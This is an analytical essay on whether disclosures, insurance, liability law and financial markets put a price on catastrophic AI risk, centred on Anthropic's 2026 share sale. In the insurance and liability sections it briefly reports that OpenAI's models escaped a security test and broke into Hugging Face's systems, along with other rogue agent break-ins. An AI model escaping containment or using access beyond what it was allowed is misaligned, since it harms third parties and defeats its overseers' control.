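Neither kind of public document has to include a revenue forecast, and a company selling shares for the first time has a strong reason to leave one out. The safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if it labels them as predictions and adds meaningful warnings. It does not cover initial public offerings, so a company that put a 2030 revenue forecast in its first prospectus and then missed it would risk being sued by its new shareholders.

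Most of what the public knows about AI companies' long-term forecasts comes from leaks. The technology news site The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI expected revenue of about $200 billion in 2030, and that Anthropic expected up to $70 billion in 2028. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Anthropic projected a revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of $20 billion by the end of 2026 in its base case and $26 billion in its best case.

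These scenarios differ in how much customers buy. None of the three reports mentioned a scenario in which an AI disaster or a government order stopped the business. This omission is weak evidence about what managers discuss, because reporters saw a few headline figures and not the spreadsheets behind them. A company may well have studied a forced halt without showing it to investors.

Even a worried forecaster might leave extinction out of a revenue projection because including it would change the figure only slightly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. If a 10% chance is spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is about 4%. Allowing for that would lower OpenAI's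 expected 2030 revenue from $200 billion to $192 billion.

A 4% adjustment for catastrophic risk would be hard to notice among ordinary forecasting errors, which are far larger. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual run rate of $68 billion, which is 2.6 times the best case Reuters had reported a year earlier. Measured in lives, the same 4% chance would be an expected loss of more than 300 million.

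A forced halt belongs in the forecasts more than extinction does, because the company would survive it and still have bills to pay. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, almost all of it on computing, and must pay much of that whether or not it uses the machines. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and nearly $70 billion in payments due over the following twelve months. If a halt cut its revenue to zero, it could probably survive for one year, but a second would be much harder. An investor could estimate the probability of such a halt and its effect on the value of the shares, so its absence from the reported forecasts is more surprising than that of extinction.

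### The odds that insiders give in public

Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% and Hubinger's of more than 10% are far above anything a reader could infer from the accounts or the risk factors. Elon Musk has repeatedly estimated 10% to 20%.

The figures aren't all estimates of the same thing. Nolan describes Amodei's as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei gave the range in a 2023 interview as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which includes disasters that most people would survive. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years. He said that the risk from current models is low, and that he worries about the much more capable systems that recursive self-improvement might produce. All three men were judging AI as a whole, so the risk from any one company's models must be smaller.

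According to Anthropic's prospectus, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers don't take appropriate care. The sentence doesn't mention that the chief executive is among those concerned, or that he has given a numerical estimate of the risk. The wording remained through the prospectus's amendments, and DMNews quoted it in full the day after the shares began trading.

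Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He complains that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treated aligning AI with human intentions as a mostly routine problem. In his view, the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors. He also thinks it understated how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety, even though investors would bear the cost.

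The other reading starts from the purpose of a prospectus, which is to tell buyers of shares how they could lose money. As DMNews points out, the law doesn't require the company to warn anyone else. Because of limited liability, a shareholder loses the same amount in a disaster that bankrupts Anthropic as in one that ends humanity. On this reading, the prospectus doesn't need to give extinction more space than bankruptcy, and the probability of extinction matters to the buyer only as part of the total chance of losing the whole investment.

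Lawyers would also have had good reason to keep Amodei's number out. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion in a share offering can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. His estimate of 10% to 25% rests on personal judgement, and a company that printed it would have to explain where it came from. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

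The legal reading explains well why the filing gives no number and why it keeps describing dangers as harm to the business, but it explains the tone less well. Item 105 didn't stop Anthropic from writing that its own chief executive considers a catastrophe a serious possibility, and under the same rules, companies are supposed to use plain English and avoid the passive voice. Mowshowitz therefore has the better case on the wording of that one sentence. His charge is weaker against the filing as a whole, because a company that only wanted to reassure buyers would have left out Anthropic's warnings that its models could help people build weapons and that the company may become less able to tell whether they are safe.

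Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, accepts that the prospectus meets shareholders' needs but wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to set out the harms to workers, patients and others who never bought a share. He and the charity Oxfam built a register of 103 AI risks, which he uses to look for gaps in the prospectus. For instance, Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow.

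As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti objects that its reports so far describe effort, not results. His proposal would reveal more of the harm to outsiders, but most of his examples are harms that have already happened, such as a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands. Somebody would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and neither securities law nor accounting standards give a company any reason to publish that estimate.

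## Can liability and insurance make AI companies carry the cost?

An insurer can't sell cover for a loss without estimating its probability and size. Both estimates are missing from AI companies' accounts and prospectuses. Liability and insurance together could therefore put a price on AI risk, at least for accidents that a company or its insurer could pay for.

### How liability turns a danger into a bill

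Suppose a developer's AI agents have a 1% chance each year of causing an accident for which courts would award $500 million. The expected damages are $5 million a year. An insurer offers to cover the damages for $6.5 million a year, which includes a 30% markup for its expenses and profit. If the developer buys the policy, it pays for the risk every year, even if the accident never happens.

A monitoring system that costs $1 million a year would halve the chance of an accident. Expected damages would fall to $2.5 million and the premium to $3.25 million. The developer would save $3.25 million by spending $1 million, so it would have a reason to install the system even if no regulator required it or knew it existed.

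Insurers have improved safety this way before. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites American fire insurers, who in 1896 founded the association that still drafts model fire codes. Car insurers later paid for the institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design.

The developer saves money only if the insurer can check that the monitoring system is running. Otherwise the insurer will keep charging $6.5 million, and the developer has less reason to buy the system. An insured developer may also become less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard.

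### Where the chain breaks for a catastrophe

A company buys liability insurance to protect what it owns. Coverage for damages beyond that would help only the victims, so a company facing the judgment-proof problem has little reason to pay for it. In the earlier example of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm, a developer worth $1.5 trillion would not want to insure the remaining $8.5 trillion.

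Insurers couldn't sell that much cover anyway. All US property and casualty insurers together have a little over $1 trillion of capital. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that covering a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". Anthropic also said it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

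Insurers also have little loss history for setting premiums, and EconoFact notes that they lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. The losses CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, in a dispute over an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Even many more claims like these would do little to help insurers estimate the chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic.

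AI risk is also hard to insure because one faulty model can harm thousands of policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $1 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 and will almost never see more than 130, so $130 million is nearly always enough. If all the customers use the same model and it has a 1% chance of failing for everyone, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer needs $10 billion on hand to pay the claims if the model fails. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that produces 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

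Finally, victims have to prove that the developer caused their loss. After an attack with an engineered virus, a court might ask whether the attacker could have got the same help from another model or a textbook, and whether the attacker's crime relieves the developer of responsibility. This uncertainty lowers the damages a developer can expect to pay, as does harm that can't be traced to its source.

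Insurance coverage can also depend on what caused the loss. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, most cyber policies apply only if there was an unauthorised human intruder or malicious code that a human deployed. An AI agent acting without human direction doesn't clearly meet either condition.

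### What insurers sell now

OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It was considering self-insurance, setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures.

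Self-insurance helps a company pay a claim promptly, but no outsider judges the danger or charges for it. A captive insurer that keeps all of the risk also doesn't increase the total that victims could collect. For a large claim, a leading developer's own money matters far more than its insurance. Anthropic's $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 was 440 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

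Companies that use AI are often insured for it without having asked, because policies written before the technology spread neither include nor exclude it. The industry calls this "silent" cover. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that silent cover may account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The figure comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and co-authors including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider its warnings overblown and part of a push for new products.

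Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. According to CSIS, state regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI. These numbers overstate how much cover has disappeared so far, because an insurer can file an exclusion and not use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own.

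A few insurers sell policies for AI. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per customer for losses such as those caused by a model's false statements, and AIUC covers up to $50 million. Some AI policies cover only a model that the customer has declared in advance, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. In discussing the second exclusion, Bloomberg Law also cites Anthropic's admission that developers can't fully control what their models do.

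Ordinary cyber policies have gaps too. They usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, according to a CNBC report relayed in Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, so they would not cover many of the worst consequences of an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

AI developers also pass some of the risk to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous twelve months. However, OpenAI, like several rivals, separately protects customers against copyright and similar claims. These terms don't bind members of the public who never agreed to them, so OpenAI could still owe them damages.

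Insurers may come to cover more AI risk than they do now. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that policies worth billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It suggests that catastrophes may instead need a mutual fund owned by developers, special bonds or government support.

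Growth in AI insurance wouldn't guarantee safer behaviour. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurance largely failed to improve security, because insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements poorly. For AI, an insurer's ability to inspect a developer's safeguards may therefore matter as much as the size of the policy.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

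If companies don't choose to buy enough cover, the law can require them to. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require liability insurance for AI companies. Shavell's 2005 analysis of compulsory liability insurance found that it makes firms more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take, but can make them less careful otherwise.

The best evidence that such a rule can work comes from Texas oil and gas producers, whom the economist Judson Boomhower studied in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Producers must plug a well when they finish with it, because an unplugged well may leak into groundwater. But a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the work to the state. From late 2001, Texas required producers to post a bond, which the state could collect if they failed to clean up. The usual amounts were $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000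 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. A producer could put up the money itself or pay a yearly premium to a company that guaranteed it.

The rule took effect for each producer when its annual licence came up for renewal, so Boomhower could compare producers that already had to comply with others whose renewal was still months away. He could also separate small producers from large ones, for which the bonds were a trivial expense.

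About 6% of producers left the industry immediately. They were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut oil production by about 5% on average, while the largest producers' output didn't change. Producers abandoned fewer unplugged wells and broke fewer rules that protect groundwater. Larger firms with better records took over most of the wells that small firms gave up, and some of the most expensive production stopped.

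These results support both parts of Shavell's theory. The bonds made producers more careful and reduced activity that had been profitable only because someone else might pay for the damage. The results also show that a bond can help without covering every possible loss. But plugging a well has a fairly predictable cost, and Texas had a long record of how often producers failed to do it.

A similar rule could work for a start-up whose AI agents handle payments or medical records, where the likely damage is tens of millions of dollars. It would have less effect on a trillion-dollar developer, which can already pay claims of that size and couldn't post a $10 trillion bond. Bonds might also give the largest companies a greater share of the AI industry. In Texas this shift helped because the larger firms had better records, but the largest AI companies build the most dangerous models.

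### The nuclear system

Nuclear power posed the same difficulty in the 1950s, when no insurer would provide unlimited cover for a reactor accident, as Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the law* recounts. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. The Act now pays for an accident in layers:

1. The plant's operator carries $500 million of private insurance.
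2. If the damage is greater, every large commercial reactor's owner pays up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of roughly $25 million. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to around $16 billion.
3. Above that total the industry owes nothing more. Congress has promised to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate victims, but has not set any money aside.

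The second layer gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities founded an institute that inspects its members' plants and compares their safety.

The cap of around $16 billion works as a subsidy because operators don't pay to insure against harm above it. Japan's government estimates that the Fukushima accident has cost the country more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. The subsidy's dollar value is much less clear. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The highest estimate is nearly 40 times the lowest, even though engineers have studied reactor accidents for decades.

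CSIS favours a staged version for AI and cites *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which sketches about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. CSIS also says the comparison with nuclear power fits badly. Reactors are few, are in known places and have a single regulator, and an accident harms one area. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different countries, and the law would need a clear test of which losses count as one AI catastrophe.

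A cap would also affect a developer differently than an electric utility. If a law limited the liability of the developer worth $1.5 trillion to $30 billion, victims of an accident that did $10 trillion of harm could claim at most $30 billion from it instead of $1.5 trillion, a 98% drop. The developer might still lose customers, but it would have less to fear from the courts than under ordinary law. The useful part of Price-Anderson is the shared fund, which doesn't need the cap, so lawmakers could copy the fund and leave the developer liable for the rest.

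### Damages for near misses

Weil, a law professor, proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster, he would let courts add punitive damages to the compensation for victims' losses, even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly. These damages would reflect the uninsurable harm that the developer had risked.

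Suppose the developer worth $1.5 trillion releases a model with a dangerous flaw. Each year, the flaw has a 1% chance of causing a near miss that does $100 million of harm and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The developer could pay at most $1.5 trillion, so victims of the catastrophe could not collect the other $8.5 trillion, an expected loss of $850 million a year. To charge the developer that much per year on average, a court would have to award punitive damages of $85 billion for each near miss ($850 million ÷ 0.01).

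A safety measure that costs $300 million a year would halve both dangers.

| Yearly saving from the measure | Without punitive damages | With punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for near misses | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Shareholders' own loss in a catastrophe | $75 million | $75 million |
| Punitive damages | $0 | $425 million |
| Total | $75.5 million | $500.5 million |

The developer buys the measure only if it faces punitive damages, and its total saving then equals society's.

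The award of $85 billion is 850 times the harm the near miss caused. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) allowed courts to consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, which supports Weil's argument. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would kill would be outside the lawsuit. Many states also require malice or recklessness, so legislatures or courts would have to change that rule as well.

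The right award also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. It would be $8.5 billion if the chance were 1 in 100,000 and $850 billion if it were 1 in 1,000. Juries might therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but awarding nothing amounts to treating the chance as zero.

Weil's proposal for punitive damages is hardest to apply to catastrophes that happen without an earlier near miss. A developer could also avoid the damages by hiding small accidents, or by fixing the flaws that cause them while leaving the larger danger alone. And an $85 billion award would exceed the assets of most companies. Weil would therefore combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance and with strict liability for the most capable models. But some states, including California and New York, don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages.

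The Hugging Face break-in shows why the idea is appealing and why it would be hard to apply. According to CSIS, the intruding models touched no customer data, so ordinary damages might be small compared with the danger the incident revealed. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for a full log and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI has not agreed. Under Weil's rule, a court would have to decide how close models that were looking for the answers to a test had come to causing a catastrophe.

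*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government require developers to pay for an indemnity, with fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. Developers would then be charged without waiting for a near miss. This avoids the limits on punitive damages, but it still requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and the government would have to trust the experts' estimates enough to charge companies based on them.

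### Who is liable in late 2026

No federal statute in the United States specifically assigns liability for a large AI accident, so victims have to rely mainly on ordinary state law, suing for negligence or over a defective product. In California, since January 2026, a company can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The state's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of its safety and reporting rules, but it doesn't make the developer compensate victims.

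European Union law goes further, at least as written. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software and AI as products and makes producers pay for harm caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes this too hard to prove. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover property used purely for business, so a company would need another legal route if an AI destroyed its computers. The European Commission formally withdrew a separate proposed AI Liability Directive in July 2025.

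Several US state measures would limit developers' liability or give them an advantage in court.

| Measure | What the developer must do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | Publish safety, security and transparency reports, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | No liability for "critical harms" |
| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Have a licensed private body verify its system | A presumption that it isn't liable for the kinds of harm that the body checked |
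| California SB 813 (bill) | Have a licensed private body certify its system | Protection from some liability |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 (law; pilot starts July 2027) | Have a licensed private body verify a particular use of AI | Verification counts as evidence in civil cases |

OpenAI testified in favor of the Illinois bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while avoiding a patchwork of state rules, according to a WIRED report reproduced by SoylentNews. The bill defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer that had published its reports could therefore owe compensation for carelessly causing $900 million of damage but nothing for carelessly causing $1.1 billion. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who opposes the bill, gave it little chance of passing. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Backing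 Law That Protects It When AI Causes Mass Deaths* that experts are concerned the bill could set a national standard if it passed.

The private verifiers in the other three measures follow an idea developed by Fathom, a non-profit organisation. CSIS also recommends the idea, in a paper Fathom sponsored. Verification could give insurers the inspection they lack. Under Ohio's bill, a developer that misled its verifier would lose its protection, but victims would need clear and convincing evidence of deception, concealment or intentional misconduct, so a developer that was only careless would usually escape liability. Once it passed the check, a developer could expect to pay less in damages, so liability would give it less reason to be careful.

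Most proposals in Congress would expand AI developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers that failed to take reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposes the bill, arguing that it would divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would add strict liability and void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's responsibility. Voiding such terms could stop developers from passing so much of the risk to their customers.

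The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 increased the pressure. In September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat followed on 7 October with a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers.

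Senate leaders were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would stop states from enforcing some of their own laws. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes the terms as unsettled. The bill would raise a developer's expected damages only if victims could sue over a breach of this duty, and it could lower them if it displaced state laws under which victims can sue now.

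Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle to act on AI's harms, partly because President Trump objects to anything that might slow the industry. The accord he signed with six technology executives in September relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits.

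## Do investors put a price on catastrophic AI risk?

Investors who think an AI developer might cause a disaster can price that risk by offering less for its shares, without waiting for an accountant, an insurer or a court to do so. Whether offering less makes financial sense depends largely on whether anyone would survive the disaster.

### Extinction and survivable disasters

Suppose that a share in an AI developer will pay $120 a year from now and a government bond will pay $100, but there is a 10% chance of one of two dangers. The first is extinction, which would make both assets worthless. The second is an accident that leads the government to ban the developer's products, so the share pays nothing but the bond still pays $100.

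| | No danger | 10% chance of extinction | 10% chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the share's payment | $120 | $108 | $108 |
| Expected value of the bond's payment | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| Bonds that one share is worth | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.08 |

Extinction lowers the value of the share and the bond by the same proportion, so an investor choosing between them has no reason to change her choice. The ban makes the share worth 10% less relative to the bond. A lawsuit or nationalisation that wiped out the shareholders' investment would have the same effect as the ban.

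Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general version of this result. They start from a standard formula for the price of an asset:

price = E[M × payment]

E is the average over all possible futures, and M is what an extra dollar in a particular future is worth to investors today. M is zero in any future where everyone is dead. If two assets pay on the same date, the chance that humanity survives until then multiplies both prices, so it cancels out of their ratio.

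M is high in futures where people are poor, because an extra dollar then matters more to them. If a dollar would be worth twice as much after the accident in the example, the bond's value would rise to $110 and the share's would stay at $108. The share would then be worth 0.98 bonds, 18% less than without the danger. A survivable catastrophe that impoverished many people should therefore lower a developer's share price by more than its probability suggests.

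The chance of survival cancels out only when comparing payments due on the same date. An extinction in 2035 wouldn't affect a bond repaid in 2030, but it would wipe out the profits an AI company hopes to earn in the 2040s. Investors who feared extinction should be less willing to pay for any payment due in the distant future, including a government's repayment of a loan, so governments would have to offer higher interest rates.

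### Interest rates as a measure of fear

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to cause either extinction or explosive growth. The simplest version of their argument uses an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

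Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth of 1% a year, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%, because people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save and want to borrow.

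A risk of extinction increases ρ, and a 1% chance each year adds about one percentage point to the real rate. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If all investors agreed with him, ten-year real rates would be at least one percentage point higher.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked government bonds. Payments on these bonds rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. Where forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real yields were about 0.6 points higher. Changes in expected growth were also associated with changes in real yields, but explained no more than 10% of the variation.

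The evidence about extinction is less direct because it comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how a whole economy responds to a shared danger.

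Even if the theory is right, a high interest rate could be good or bad news. An earlier version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) called the extremes "doom" and "bliss", where bliss is growth so fast that nobody lacks anything. An extra dollar is worthless in both, so they affect asset prices identically.

Low rates are also hard to interpret. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings better products as well as more of them. If people expected AI to let them buy an extra 30 years of healthy life in 2045, they might save more now, which would push rates down. Chow and colleagues accept that new products could break the link between growth and interest rates, but the prospect of extinction would still raise rates because nobody would be alive to buy the products. People may also save more if AI makes their future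 income less certain, for example by threatening their jobs.

A trader who expects extinction may not be able to profit from being right. She could bet against long-term bonds, but she would make money only if other investors came to share her fear early enough for her to spend the gains. That gives well-informed pessimists less reason to trade on their views. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues wrote that the low interest rates at the time could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

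### Where interest rates stand now

Rates have risen a lot since then. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports that the market yield averaged 2.04% in May and was 2.91% on 2 December. The 30-year real yield was 3.19% in late November.

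More ordinary causes than AI could explain the rise in real yields. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributed most of the year's rise up to August to an inflation shock. By November, investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate in December to bring inflation down. Real yields were higher still in January 2000, when the ten-year yield reached 4.41% for reasons unrelated to AI. A yield near 3% is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that growth will soon reach 30% a year, or that extinction is likely within a few years.

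These yields could reflect a smaller fear of catastrophe among investors. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, roughly the increase that Hubinger's 10% would produce.

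If AI had caused the rise in the natural rate, the rate should have gone up when investors learned about new models. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes over three-day windows around important AI releases and found that each of their four measures of the natural rate fell, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, which they call a puzzle. Their method would miss fears that grew slowly between releases, so it doesn't rule out AI entirely.

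Andrews and Farboodi also found that yields fell, on average, around 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. To check that this wasn't luck, they compared the declines with yield changes around randomly chosen dates. The declines were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

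In the simplest model, the average release either lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points, or lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 points. Either would be a strange response to news of faster AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi offer other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save much of their income, or faster growth making government debt safer. Their results suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, but not that new models make them more afraid of extinction.

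### What Anthropic's share price can reveal

Anthropic's share sale was a more direct test, because buyers had to decide what a company that warns of existential risk was worth. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion, according to The Paypers (2026). Their estimates fell to $1.4–1.5 trillion later that month, after the company briefed them on its finances. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 index of large companies lost 6.4%, and the valuations under discussion fell to $1.2–1.3 trillion.

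Demand was stronger than those figures suggested. Anthropic had set a range of $70 to $78 a share but sold at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which increased the amount raised from $81 billion to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, reached $115 and closed at about $97.17, up 17.1% on the offer price.

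The reported reasons for the lower estimates were Anthropic's finances and a falling stock market. Hürriyet Daily News adds that some investors worried about a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic Congress and about growing public hostility to AI. Regulation and public anger are two of the main ways a survivable disaster would hurt shareholders. But voters may also want stricter rules because of lost jobs or higher electricity bills, so these investors may not have been worried about catastrophe.

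The prospectus, which warned of risks to humanity, appeared on 26 October, while the estimates were falling. The warnings probably didn't cause much of the fall, since Amodei had been saying similar things in public for years and buyers could already have allowed for them. The first-day rise doesn't show that investors dismissed the danger, because banks often price new shares below what investors will pay, and the average US offering since 1980 has risen by nearly 20% on its first day.

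A share price combines the chance of disaster with the value of success, and an outsider can't separate them. If a disaster would make the shares worthless, a $1.5 trillion valuation could reflect a 10% chance of disaster for a company otherwise worth $1.67 trillion, or a 40% chance for one otherwise worth $2.5 trillion. Buyers' estimates moved by more than $500 billion in about six weeks, so a $170 billion discount for a 10% risk would be hard to spot.

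Chow and colleagues give more reasons why AI companies' share prices are difficult to interpret. A government might nationalise a company whose AI was extremely successful, so shareholders could lose everything even without an accident. Faster growth would increase future profits but also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall.

The price of a developer's debt would be easier to interpret, because a lender gets no more than the agreed interest however well the company does. Suppose a one-year loan to a developer pays three percentage points more than a government bond, and lenders would recover nothing if the developer failed. Lenders then think the chance of failure is at most about 3%. That includes failure through a price war or an unpaid computing bill, so they must think the chance of ruin through an AI disaster is lower still. Extinction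 wouldn't affect the difference between the two rates, since neither borrower would repay.

### How share prices respond to accidents

Economists use event studies to estimate how much an accident cost a company's shareholders. They take the date investors learned of the accident and measure how much more the company's shares fell than those of similar companies. OpenAI was private when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and Anthropic was private until November, so neither had a daily share price during that summer's break-ins.

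Private valuations are a poor substitute. OpenAI's target valuation fell that autumn, but companies negotiate valuations only occasionally, and by then investors have also learned about the company's revenue, its rivals and the state of the stock market. Companies with stakes in OpenAI, such as Microsoft and SoftBank, are listed, but they own so much else that a modest change in OpenAI's value would hardly affect their share prices.

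Accidents in other industries show that shareholders react strongly after a disaster. BP's shares lost about half their value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in April 2010. If investors had expected such an accident, the share price would already have reflected much of the loss. The fall suggests that they had allowed little for it, although even a careful investor would have deducted only a small amount for a rare event.

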